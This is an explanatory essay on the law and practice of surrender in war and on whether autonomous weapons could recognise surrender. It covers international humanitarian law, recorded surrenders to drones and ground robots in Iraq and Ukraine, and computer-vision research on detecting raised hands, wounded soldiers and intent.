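# Surrender to machines, and between machines, in autonomous warfare

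## What is surrender, and why do armies accept it?

To surrender is to stop fighting and submit to the enemy. Under modern law, once a soldier has clearly shown that he is giving up, the other side may no longer attack him. Lawyers call such a person *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", a term that also covers prisoners and anyone too badly wounded or too sick to defend himself. Sparing an enemy who surrenders is called giving quarter.

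Surrender depends on someone on the other side who can see the gesture and hold fire. A weapon that finds and attacks targets without a human decision may not detect that a person has surrendered. If both sides send such weapons against each other, there may be nobody in the fight who can give up, and the fighting could continue until one side has nothing left.

People surrender as individuals, as units and as states, and one kind of surrender does not always bring the others. A soldier surrenders by dropping his rifle and raising his hands. A unit surrenders when its commander agrees terms or orders everyone to lay down their arms. The largest such surrender since the Second World War, according to *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023), was that of 93,000 Pakistani soldiers to the Indian Army in 1971. A state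 surrenders through its government, as Japan did in 1945, and this political act ends a war rather than just a battle. A soldier can give up while his state fights on for years, or keep fighting after his state has surrendered. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda fought on in the Philippines until 1974 because he took the leaflets announcing the end of the war for enemy tricks, and he stopped only when his former commander flew out and relieved him of duty in person.

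### The law

For most of history, a defeated soldier had no right to be spared. *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) explains that Roman commanders could do as they pleased with captives, and that medieval chivalry obliged knights to spare other knights but did not protect common soldiers, non-Christians or any city that had refused to yield before the assault. In 1863 Abraham Lincoln issued the Union army the Lieber Code, the first systematic code of the laws of war, which forbade refusing quarter. By about 1900 most legal writers accepted that custom protected anyone who surrendered unconditionally.

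Article 23 of the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 made the protection of surrendering soldiers part of a treaty. Paragraph (c) forbids killing or wounding an enemy who "has surrendered at discretion", meaning without conditions, after laying down his arms or losing his means of defence. Paragraph (d) forbids declaring that no quarter will be given.

The fullest wording is in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty on wars between states that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It came into force in December 1978, and 169 states had accepted it by 1 April 2010, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these treaties. The United States signed the Protocol but has never ratified it.

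Article 40 of the Protocol prohibits ordering "that there shall be no survivors", threatening an adversary with this, and conducting hostilities on that basis. A force can breach the last prohibition without anyone giving such an order or making such a threat.

Article 41 forbids attacks on a person "who is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat. A person has that status if he is in the enemy's power, if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or if unconsciousness, wounds or sickness leave him unable to defend himself. In each case, he is protected only if he abstains from any hostile act and does not try to escape.

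Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to believe that the law protects you, or obliges you to protect him, "with intent to betray that confidence". Feigning surrender is one of the article's examples. Camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation are lawful ruses because they don't deceive the enemy about who is legally protected.

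Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, so an attacker is judged by what he ought to have seen and cannot excuse himself by saying he never looked. The customary rule, which also binds states outside the Protocol, is less explicit. The ICRC's formulation, Rule 47, covers persons "who are recognized as hors de combat" and omits those who should be. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since Buchan reads a standard of reasonableness into both treaty and custom. He asks whether the person made a positive act that clearly showed he was quitting the fight, whether the enemy could reasonably have discerned it in the circumstances, and whether the person then submitted unconditionally.

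What is reasonable depends on the situation and the equipment. A soldier who meets the enemy at speed and at night may miss a surrender without breaking the law. A commander who has his enemy pinned down at a distance may have to check through night-vision goggles or good binoculars before he fires, if he has them and the delay would not make him lose his objective. Better sensors would therefore seem to raise what the law expects of an attacker, but that expectation has limits. In the 1991 Gulf War, US tanks with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. The US report on the incident argued that a man who fights to the last possible moment risks his opponent not seeing him surrender, or being unable to halt the assault in time.

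A harder disagreement is over whether a surrender counts if the enemy cannot accept it. The US Department of Defense holds in its manual that a surrender takes effect only if the other side can feasibly accept it, which means taking custody of the person safely. Its example is an anti-aircraft crew that fires on one aircraft and raises its hands seconds before the next one attacks. The second aircraft cannot land and take prisoners. Jasutis and colleagues reply that Article 41 contains no such condition, and that a soldier is hors de combat from the moment he clearly expresses the intention to surrender. The text supports their reading, because Article 41 also requires captors who cannot evacuate their prisoners in unusual combat conditions to release them. But the American example has some force as a point about time, since a pilot seconds from releasing a weapon may be unable to see the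 raised hands or to stop.

During the Iraq war, the crew of a US Apache helicopter radioed that two insurgents wanted to surrender. Headquarters relayed a military lawyer's advice that "they cannot surrender to aircraft", and the crew killed both men. Buchan agrees with the scholar Adam Roberts, who called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". Roberts holds that people on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if they do so clearly and unequivocally. The same question arises for any weapon with nobody aboard to take prisoners.

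Surrender also takes time. Michael Cottier, in a legal commentary reproduced on the Case Matrix Network website, explains that the ban on attack protects soldiers from when they lay down their arms until they come into the enemy's power and gain the fuller rights of prisoners of war. During that interval, a surrendering soldier must keep obeying reasonable instructions, such as to lie down or stand still. If he refuses, states generally treat the refusal as a hostile act, and he becomes a target again. Each person's conduct is judged separately. Jasutis and colleagues describe forty soldiers who put down their weapons and walk towards the enemy lines, until twenty of them suddenly start running. The captors must judge from context whether the runners are attacking or fleeing fire from their own side. The twenty who keep walking remain protected if their intention to surrender is still clear.

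Soldiers who want to stop fighting must take the initiative to surrender. Under the laws of war, an attacker has no general duty to offer them the chance, however hopeless their position, and retreating troops remain lawful targets because they may regroup and fight again. Article 42 makes one exception, for people who parachute from an aircraft in distress. Nobody may attack them during their descent, and if they land in enemy-held territory they must have an opportunity to surrender, unless they are plainly engaging in a hostile act. This protection does not cover airborne troops.

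### How people signal it

The treaties give little detail on which gestures count as surrender. On land, the accepted signal is to lay down weapons and raise both hands, though a soldier taken by surprise may surrender by raising his arms while still carrying a weapon. Both signals appear in many national military manuals.

Military manuals disagree on what a white flag means. Those of Belgium, France and Cameroon treat it as a sign of surrender, while those of the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire treat it as a request to talk. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, a captain who raised a white flag at sea was also asking for a parley, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The U.S. Understanding of the Laws of Naval Warfare*. Under British guidance, the flag officially means only a wish to communicate, but in practice it means surrender when a few soldiers show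 it during a fight. Confusion over a white flag can be deadly. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised one, and a British lieutenant went forward with two men to accept what he took for a surrender. All three were killed by enemy fire, which may have come from other Argentines who did not know about the flag.

A tank crew cannot raise its hands from inside the vehicle. Jasutis and colleagues suggest that the commander show surrender by turning the main gun away from the captors and ordering the crew out. A warship traditionally surrenders by lowering its flag. A submerged submarine has to surface before it can show that it is surrendering. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Allies had to tell the U-boats still at sea to surface, report their position by radio, and fly a black or blue flag.

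Aircraft crews have no settled signal for surrender. The ICRC's 1987 commentary describes waggling the wings while opening the cockpit as a generally accepted signal. Jasutis and colleagues find no universally accepted standard, and their view seems more convincing, since few pilots of a fast jet could open the cockpit in flight and a missile crew many kilometres away would not see the signal. They advise a pilot to try everything, including announcing the surrender by radio, jettisoning weapons and lowering the landing gear. But an aircraft in flight remains armed or at least dangerous, and its pilot can hardly lay down his arms while flying it, so parachuting out is the clearest course.

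The signals vary between countries and types of unit, so the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that recognising surrender is a matter of recognising intentions. The soldier means to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, means the enemy to see this, and means to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. This last aim is close to what "should be recognized" requires of the attacker. If the intention is genuine, the signal itself changes the soldier's status, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

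### What the winner gets out of it

Sparing people who surrender is humane, and there is no military need to kill someone who has stopped being a threat. Armies also have a selfish reason to accept surrender. Trapped soldiers who expect to die whatever they do will keep shooting, and some of the attackers will die killing them. If surrender is safe, the shooting stops sooner. Sparrow considers the lives saved on the winning side an especially strong practical reason to accept surrender. However, captors have to approach people who may still be armed, then search them, guard them and move them to safety.

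Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows why the bargain is fragile. A *player* is anyone who makes a choice, here the attackers and a group of trapped defenders. A *strategy* is a player's plan for every situation he might face. A *payoff* is a number that ranks an outcome for a player, with higher numbers for outcomes he prefers. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only his own.

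Suppose that attackers and defenders meet only once, and give each outcome an invented payoff. If the defenders fight to the end, the attackers get −5 for the men they lose and the defenders get 0. If the defenders surrender and the attackers spare them, the attackers get 0 and the defenders get 10. If the defenders surrender and the attackers kill them anyway, the attackers get 1, because they have no prisoners to guard, and the defenders get −1. Once the defenders have disarmed, the attackers do better by killing them, so they do. The defenders foresee this and fight on. In this equilibrium, both sides do worse than they would if the defenders surrendered and the attackers spared them.

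Real armies expect to meet the same enemy again. An attacker who gains 1 from a massacre today may lose 5 at every later position once other defenders hear of it. Courts martial also discourage massacres, because the punishment outweighs the gain. If the attacker risks only machines, however, he loses only the price of the hardware at each later position, so he has less selfish reason to give quarter.

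Faked surrenders make soldiers less willing to accept real ones, because accepting becomes dangerous. In Iraq in 2003, after at least two ambushes in which Iraqis pretended to surrender and killed US Marines, American soldiers became much more willing to shoot anyone who did not follow the surrender procedure exactly. Jasutis and colleagues also cite Sri Lanka in 2001, where the army reported many dead Tamil Tiger fighters and very few prisoners. The army's chief said the Tigers hid suicide bombers among surrendering groups, so few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, but the ban on perfidy exists to prevent the kind of breakdown he described.

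### Degrees of autonomy in weapons

Weapons differ in how much of this their operators leave to them. A remotely operated weapon has no crew aboard, but a person at a distance watches through its sensors and decides on each attack. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, even if it guides itself to them. In 2023 the department defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a system still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it.

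States define "autonomous weapon" differently. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) notes that the American definition covers missile interceptors, anti-radar missiles and even landmines, some of which have existed for decades. Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much narrower definition in 2017, requiring a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no such weapons and no plans to develop them. It has since softened the wording. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that is close to the American one but limited to systems capable of attacking in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill, so even this definition covers weapons meant only for use against objects. The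 broad American definition is more useful for questions about surrender, because what matters there is whether a person looks at the target before the weapon strikes, however sophisticated the weapon is.

The categories describe how a weapon is used as much as what type of hardware it is. A pilot may steer a small drone by video for most of its flight, choose a vehicle to attack, and let the drone home in on it unaided over the last few hundred metres. If the vehicle's crew climbs out with raised hands during that final approach, the pilot may no longer be able to call off the attack.

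## How have soldiers surrendered to machines so far?

Soldiers have been surrendering to uncrewed machines since 1991. In the cases with enough detail to judge, a person was watching through the machine's camera and decided what to do. Operators were remotely controlling the robots that some reports of surrenders describe as "autonomous".

### Aircraft over Kuwait and Iraq

The first reported surrender to a drone happened at the end of the Gulf War, on Faylaka Island off Kuwait. The battleship USS Missouri had shelled the Iraqi trenches there, correcting its aim with a Pioneer, a small propeller-driven reconnaissance drone. According to the US Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, a second battleship, USS Wisconsin, then flew its own Pioneer low over the island so that the defenders would hear the engine and expect more shells. They waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets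 at the drone. Its crew called Wisconsin's captain and asked, "Sir, they want to surrender, what should I do with them?" US ground forces later captured the men, according to a photo caption from AFLO Images.

Accounts of the incident differ. A US Navy history of the war credits Missouri's drone and says there were hundreds of soldiers with white flags, while a book quoted by PBS says there were five. *Drone of the Day* claims that its author "completely debunked" the story, but leaves the evidence to the author's book, *Unmanned*. Something like it probably happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Giving Up*, published on 28 February 1991, reported an American officer's statement that armed Iraqis had tried to surrender to a drone. The Navy also says that people tried to signal to the Pioneer drones of all its drone units, so the famous version may combine several incidents.

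On 22 February 2007, an Apache crew in Iraq killed two surrendering men on legal advice. The crew were aboard the helicopter, but the case matters here because they had recognised the surrender. The men had fled a mortar site in a dump truck and came out to surrender after the crew fired on them. When the crew attacked again, a Hellfire missile missed, the men ran into a shack, and the crew got permission to destroy it. According to one line of the log, which Common Dreams (2010) quotes, the men got back into the truck and drove north before the crew was cleared to fire. Trying to escape would weaken their claim to protection. But the lawyer's reasoning, that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, would have denied them protection however clearly they gave up.

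Other helicopter crews in the same war did accept surrenders, although they needed ground troops to take the prisoners. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011) describes a log from six weeks earlier, in which a helicopter fired eight rockets at a truck and two men climbed out and surrendered to it. Ground troops came to detain them. In another log, published by Channel 4 News, a helicopter team kept a surrendering man in sight until troops arrived.

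The logs can also omit a failed surrender. Video from 2004 shows a man leaving his car with his hands behind his head before the crew of an Apache helicopter kills him. The log of that attack mentions the destroyed vehicle and the weapons that troops found, but not his apparent attempt to surrender.

### Following a quadcopter

The first filmed surrender to a drone in Ukraine took place in November 2022 and was unplanned. According to Deccan Herald, its success persuaded the Ukrainian military to expand on the idea. That December, the General Staff published a Russian-language video explaining how to surrender to a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors.

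The soldier first contacts "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian project for Russians who want to give up, and receives coordinates and a time to meet a quadcopter. He has to be punctual because it can stay in the air only briefly, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones* (2022). When it appears, he looks at it and raises his arms. The drone moves up and down a few metres, then leads him at walking pace towards Ukrainian troops, who take him prisoner. If its battery runs low, it flies back and the soldier waits for another drone, which he must signal in the same way, according to the instructions quoted in Schneier's *How to Surrender to a Drone* (2022).

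This procedure removes much of the ambiguity of an ordinary surrender because the operator knows in advance that someone intends to give up at that place and time. The soldier only has to confirm it by raising their arms.

Most soldiers who surrender to drones have not arranged it in advance. The best-documented case is that of Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript who gave up near Bakhmut on 9 May 2023. *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed him and the Ukrainians who had nearly killed him, according to Business Insider's *A Russian draftee says he surrendered to a Ukrainian drone* (2023). Drones had been dropping small explosives into his trench. He threw his gun aside and pleaded with a quadcopter overhead. At a control centre of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade, a colonel ordered his men to "try to take him alive", according to DroneXL (2023). They dropped him a note telling him to surrender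 and follow the drone, and he reached the Ukrainian positions while his own side fired at him. The drone unit's commander confirmed the surrender in McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych's *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says*.

Some drone operators can now speak to soldiers through a loudspeaker. In a video from March 2026, an operator used one to tell four Russian paratroopers to raise their hands and follow the drone. They did, and Ukrainian troops took them into custody, UNIAN reports. Other soldiers still depend on gestures. Censor.NET's *Russian soldier took off his body armour, raised his hands* (2026) describes a soldier who raised his hands and bowed repeatedly to a drone in October 2026, then removed his body armour to convince the operator. The operator spared him and led him to border guards.

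Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered after encounters with drone units in the winter of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media. The figure comes from a government that is at war with Russia and wants more of its soldiers to surrender.

### Ground robots

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a position and taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* gives the operators' account. They first struck the entrance of a Russian dugout with a small first-person-view (FPV) attack drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera, and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines. The dugout survived, so they received an order to hit it again. As a second robot approached, two surviving soldiers held up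 a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender". The operators called off the strike and sent down a quadcopter to lead the men away. Infantry then came in to secure the position.

The brigade published aerial footage of the explosion and the sign. *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, reports that the robots' pilot was miles from the front line and calls the brigade's claim to a historic first "hard to corroborate". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A drone lab on the front lines* gives a different version, with seventeen prisoners and a robot broadcasting "Surrender or die". The smaller number has better support because it matches both the operators' account and the published footage.

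In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot armed with a machine gun. DevDroid, its Ukrainian maker, released a video on 27 January. The men came out of a badly damaged building one by one with raised hands, took off their equipment and lay down beside the robot. One was bleeding. DevDroid's statement that the men had "replenished" the stock of prisoners for exchange implies that Ukrainian forces took custody of them, but the video does not show this. *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) reports that nobody could independently verify the footage, which does not show whether Ukrainian soldiers were nearby. It places the incident near Pokrovsk, while *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* (Litnarovych) places it near Lyman.

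Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* called the Droid an "autonomous combat machine", which is wrong for this incident. DevDroid stated that its users had completed the mission remotely, dev.ua's *Ukrainian NRK Droid TW-7.62 captured three Russians at once* credits the robot's operator with the capture, and the Euromaidan Press article also mentions "remote supervision". The confusion probably arose because the robot has software that detects, locks onto and tracks targets. Those functions help an operator find and aim at a person, but they don't determine whether that person is surrendering.

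Reports can also wrongly describe a robot transporting a prisoner as a capture. Earlier that January, Ukrainian special forces used a different DevDroid robot to carry a Russian prisoner away from the front, but soldiers had already captured him, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026).

On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war and that the soldiers holding it had surrendered. He gave no place, date or number of prisoners. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* identifies the operation as one the 3rd Assault Brigade carried out in July 2025. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests it may have been the Khartiya brigade's assault north of Kharkiv in December 2025. But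 the soldiers who entered the position after that assault found Russian corpses, and the newspaper that covered it reported no surrender.

The July operation fits Zelensky's words better. Defense One quotes a post by the 3rd Assault Brigade containing the sentence he used about an operation "without infantry and without losses on our side". If he meant that operation, he was presenting a nine-month-old event as news. Analysts interviewed for The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) considered the statement mainly a public relations move, and one guessed that the position was small and secondary.

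In a later operation, reported at the end of October 2026, operators from Ukraine's 159th Mechanized Brigade found two Russian soldiers and sent a drone with a loudspeaker and a ground robot with a machine gun. The drone broadcast an offer to surrender, and the two men came out with raised hands. The operators gave further commands through the loudspeaker and watched whether the men obeyed, while the robot covered the area. Soldiers from an artillery unit then took the men into custody. This account comes from Ukraine's Ground Forces, quoted in OBOZ.UA's *Система сработала отлично* ("The system worked perfectly").

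Robots can also contribute to a surrender that humans accept. In October 2026, Ukraine claimed to have captured more than 250 Russians during an offensive in which it dropped armed ground robots behind enemy lines. Operators controlled the robots from distant command centres, but the published video shows human guards with the prisoners. Many of the prisoners had run out of food. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, could not verify the video or the claim.

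### Shot while giving up

A soldier who follows a drone across open ground is visible to his own army, which may shoot him as a deserter. Anitin survived this in 2023. In February 2026, two Russians who had surrendered to Ukraine's 158th Mechanized Brigade let the brigade broadcast their voices from a drone to comrades hiding nearby. Three more came out, and Russian forces opened fire on them, according to DroneXL (2026). In October 2026, another soldier came out of a destroyed bunker to surrender to Ukrainian drones, and a Russian FPV drone hit him. The Ukrainian unit sent a ground robot to carry the wounded man out, according to UA.News' *Soldiers from the 42nd Mechanized Brigade evacuated a wounded invader*.

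These accounts come from the Ukrainian side, which has strong reason to publicise Russians shooting their own men, but much less to release footage of a Ukrainian operator missing a raised hand, or seeing one and attacking anyway. The published videos therefore prove that surrender to a remotely operated weapon can work, but they can't show how often it fails. Estimating that would require reviewing complete recordings of drone attacks, including those that ended in a death.

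### What the operator does

In the successful surrenders, the operators had to do much more than spot a white flag. They understood signals that nobody had agreed on beforehand, such as bedsheets, a cardboard sign and a man taking off his armour. In July 2025 they abandoned a strike they had been ordered to carry out. They then guided the men to soldiers who could take custody, watching them on the way. Software that recognised raised hands would do only a small part of this work.

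None of these cases tests whether an autonomous weapon could do the same. Ukraine's ground robots are "mostly still remotely operated", according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), and their autonomy tends to cover narrow tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the unit behind the July 2025 capture, told Kottasová and colleagues that a human must always make the final decision. He doubted that AI could reliably tell friend from foe, which is arguably easier than judging whether an enemy has stopped fighting.

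Remote-control links can fail, which pushes armies towards autonomy. Jamming, terrain and bad weather can cut a radio link, and a blast can sever a fibre-optic cable. In November 2026, a Ukrainian unit reported that a ground robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres along a previously scanned route without an operator's intervention. According to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*, one purpose of the technology is to keep the robot working when communications fail. That robot only navigated by itself. If a weapon also chose its targets after losing its link, no operator would see a soldier holding up a cardboard sign to surrender.

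## Can software tell that a person is surrendering?

Software can find people in drone video and, at short range and from a good angle, estimate how they are standing. Recognising surrender takes much more, and there appears to be no public test of whether software can do it in combat conditions. The available evidence comes from easier tasks, such as recognising everyday actions in drone footage.

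To recognize a surrender, an autonomous weapon would need software that detects a person, estimates his posture, follows his movements over time, establishes whether he has a weapon, and infers whether he means to give up. If each of these five steps were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right only 59% of the time. This figure is a rough guide, because a later step can sometimes make up for an earlier error, for instance if the software misses a man's raised arms but detects his white flag.

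### Finding the person and his arms

*FlyPose* (Farooq, Brenner and Stütz, 2026) describes a system that performs the first two steps aboard a drone flying at up to 40 metres. One program, the detector, draws a box around each person. A second program marks 17 points on the body inside the box, including the shoulders, elbows and wrists. If both wrists are above the head, the person's hands are up. Together, the programs take about 20 milliseconds per picture for one person, on a computer small enough for the drone to carry. In 2015, Sparrow considered robust real-time recognition from a moving machine to be beyond the best vision systems, but the software is now at least fast enough.

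Accuracy is still a problem. Farooq and colleagues scored the second program by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the program places more body points close to where human annotators put them. It is not the percentage of poses the program gets right. On UAV-Human, a large collection of drone footage, the version that runs on the drone scored 65.76. A larger version scored 73.18, but the team could not run it on the drone's computer.

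Surrender is particularly hard to recognize from above. The detector often left an extended arm out of the box it drew around a person, or included a background object that looked like an arm. The second program analyzes only what is inside the box, so it may never receive the raised arm that signals surrender.

Distance makes every step harder because a person covers fewer pixels. At 40 metres, a camera with 1,920 pixels across and a 60-degree field of view covers a width of about 46 metres. That is 42 pixels per metre, so an arm ten centimetres thick is four pixels wide. At 400 metres the same arm is less than half a pixel wide, and the man is about seven pixels tall. A zoom lens restores the detail but narrows the view, which may cut out the man's companions. In an early test, a detector built by Farooq and colleagues had a mean average precision (mAP) of 53.6 on objects that looked large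 in the image and only 18.4 on small ones.

Thermal cameras show heat, so they work at night. The detector's score on a set of thermal pictures rose from about 3 to about 50 after the team trained it on such images, which suggests that much of the difficulty was a lack of suitable training data. The estimated postures were still less reliable than in colour images, and the program mixed up left and right more often. This error matters if one hand is up and the other holds a grenade, though hardly at all if both hands are up.

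A thermal camera can also miss the signals that people rely on. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) notes that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor, and that dust or cloud can hide it. A white flag at the same temperature as its surroundings would also be hard to see in infrared. Smoke is common on battlefields, but none of the drone benchmarks described here measures its effect.

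### Following the action

In a single picture, a man raising his hands may look the same as a man about to throw something, so the software has to follow the movement. Xia, Zhang and colleagues measured how well current systems recognise 155 human actions from the air (*UAV-OVO*, 2026). They built their test on UAV-Human, which shows 119 people in 45 settings, by day and by night (*Heatmap Pooling Network for Action Recognition from RGB Videos*, 2025).

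Xia and colleagues trained each system on videos from shallow angles, with the camera pointing no more than 30 degrees below the horizontal. They then tested it on 3,100 other videos from shallow angles and 3,100 from angles steeper than 40 degrees, with the same mix of actions in both sets. Their own method recognised 67.06% of actions at shallow angles and 35.55% at steep ones. X3D-M, a rival system, recognised 68.45% at shallow angles and 25.45% at steep ones. The version of their method that did best at steep angles recognised 37.97% of actions there, but its score at shallow angles was almost five points lower.

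These figures are not estimates of how often software would recognise surrender, because choosing among 155 actions is much harder than answering yes or no about one of them. A blind guess would be right less than 1% of the time. The more relevant result is that accuracy roughly halved when the camera pointed down more steeply. The angle may not explain the whole drop, because the team filmed almost a third of the steep-angle videos separately, mostly with a different drone. But it is a plausible main cause, since a camera captures the whole body from the side and mostly head and shoulders from above. When a drone hovers over a trench, its camera points almost straight down.

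The software must also find out whether the person is armed. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Red Cat Partners with Athena AI for Artificial intelligence, Computer Vision* reports that one company's software can detect people and weapons at night, but gives no accuracy figures. In a surrender, the attacker wants to confirm that the person has no weapon, which is harder than detecting one. If the software finds no rifle, the person may have thrown it away or may have it behind their back.

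Detecting a rifle doesn't establish that a soldier is still fighting. Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet would still match that description, as would one who was surprised and raised his arms with the rifle still slung across his chest.

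### Reading an intention

Sparrow's main argument would hold even if all of these steps worked. He thinks no fixed list of gestures can be enough, because signals vary and two armies may not share the same conventions. An observer has to recognise that the soldier intends to stop fighting, to let the enemy know this, and to make the signal too clear for anyone to reasonably miss.

People are good at working out what others intend. Sparrow attributes this to millions of years in which our ancestors gained from guessing what others would do, and he expected machines to struggle with it for perhaps several decades. For example, a man lying flat may be taking cover, badly wounded, or obeying an order to lie down. His posture is the same in each case, so the software would need to know what had happened just before and what the people around him were doing. It would also have to allow for people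 who only pretend to surrender.

One reply to Sparrow is that software doesn't need to understand intentions if it can recognise the behaviour that expresses them. The legal test is whether a person "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", which an observer can see. The third intention even makes the task easier. Unlike the people in most recognition tasks, someone who badly wants the enemy to understand him will exaggerate his signals, repeat them and add new ones until they work, like the soldier who took off his body armour in front of a Ukrainian drone.

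But the soldier can help only if he knows what will convince the observer. He can guess what would convince a human operator, because it would probably convince him too, but he can't predict software's response this way. He doesn't know whether it is using colour or heat, whether it has missed his raised arms because it is directly overhead, or whether taking off his armour affects how it classifies him. He could surrender in a way that a reasonable person would find unmistakable and still be attacked. This seems to be the strongest part of Sparrow's case, and better cameras would not solve the problem.

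His estimate of several decades now looks less certain. Multimodal models, which process pictures and text together, can read a handwritten sign and describe what people in a photograph are doing. An army could also give such a model background information in ordinary language, for example that a particular enemy uses a white flag to ask for talks. This would help the model take some account of context, which a program trained only to recognise postures can't do.

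Nobody knows how reliably multimodal models would recognise surrender. *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (2026) tests them on pictures taken by low-flying drones, but a good overall score would not show that a model can tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one. The most capable multimodal models are also far larger than Farooq and colleagues' largest posture program, which they could not fit onto a drone's computer. An army could run such a model on a distant server, but the weapon would then depend on a radio link that may fail.

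### The wounded and the group

The law also protects badly wounded soldiers, who may be unable to raise their hands. The closest research on recognising them comes from battlefield medicine. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in development to help medics judge from a distance who is injured. The team used a drone to film healthy cadets acting out six behaviours: an arm injury, a head injury, limping, collapsing, crawling and running.

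The software identified the right behaviour 71.4% of the time from video alone, and 85.7% of the time when the team added data such as heart rate and breathing from sensors on the cadets' chests. A weapon would not normally have an enemy soldier's sensor data, so the video-only figure is the relevant one. Even that figure is weak evidence, because almost all of the reported accuracies are multiples of one seventh, which suggests a test set so small that one different answer could change the score by 14 percentage points.

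Two details matter more than the scores. The software relied heavily on a hand raised over the head to identify a head injury, according to the team's analysis of which parts of the picture influenced it, but the same gesture could also be the start of a surrender. Ahmad and colleagues also classed crawling as uninjured behaviour. That is reasonable for a soldier advancing under fire, but a man who has lost the use of his legs may also crawl, and a weapon that used the same categories could treat him as fit to fight.

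People who lie still are even harder to classify. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) collects images from drone videos of recent conflicts, some showing wounded or dead soldiers and others soldiers in hiding. From above, a wounded man and a soldier lying in ambush may both look like motionless shapes on the ground.

In a group, software also has to keep track of who is who. If three soldiers stand up in a trench and one raises his hands, it has to link the surrender to the right man and keep track of him as they all move. In the ATRACT footage, the tracking software confused the cadets when they overlapped, swapped places or left the picture and came back. The team had to correct the identities afterwards by comparing positions and paths. A weapon that made the same mistake could spare the wrong man and attack the one who surrendered. Farooq and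 colleagues' posture program also struggled when several people stood close together in one box. None of these studies tests a group in which only some people surrender. Even if the software classifies everyone correctly, a weapon that carries an explosive may still kill a man who has surrendered if he is standing next to someone still fighting.

### The missing test

Developers have claimed that their software can recognise surrender gestures. Riotact (2023), an Australian news site, reported that one military system could tell whether people were standing, lying down or holding up their hands "as if surrendering". The report gave no accuracy figure.

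A larger Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, used military scenes but tested how people respond to labels like those that vision software produces. The researchers showed staged videos to 81 trainee officers and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Each video showed someone holding an object such as a rifle, a camera or a phone, and some videos carried labels. The labels made no significant difference to decisions in these simple scenes. But nobody in the videos surrendered, and the researchers had written the labels themselves, some of them deliberately wrong, so the study doesn't show how often real software would produce the right ones.

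Hinck and colleagues outline how to build a surrender classifier. They would gather drone footage from the internet and military archives, label it, and train a program to distinguish protected people from fighters by their posture. The program could then alert an operator or abort the attack. They did not build or test it. They also suggest that the software could instead recognise people who are fighting and treat everyone else as protected. This would help a wounded man who can't signal. It would also spare resting or retreating soldiers, who are lawful targets, so armies might be reluctant to accept it.

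Internet footage would make a poor training set on its own because the published videos of surrenders to Ukrainian drones mostly show successful ones, and training would most require examples that operators missed. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn that such systems can quickly perform worse when real scenes differ from their training data.

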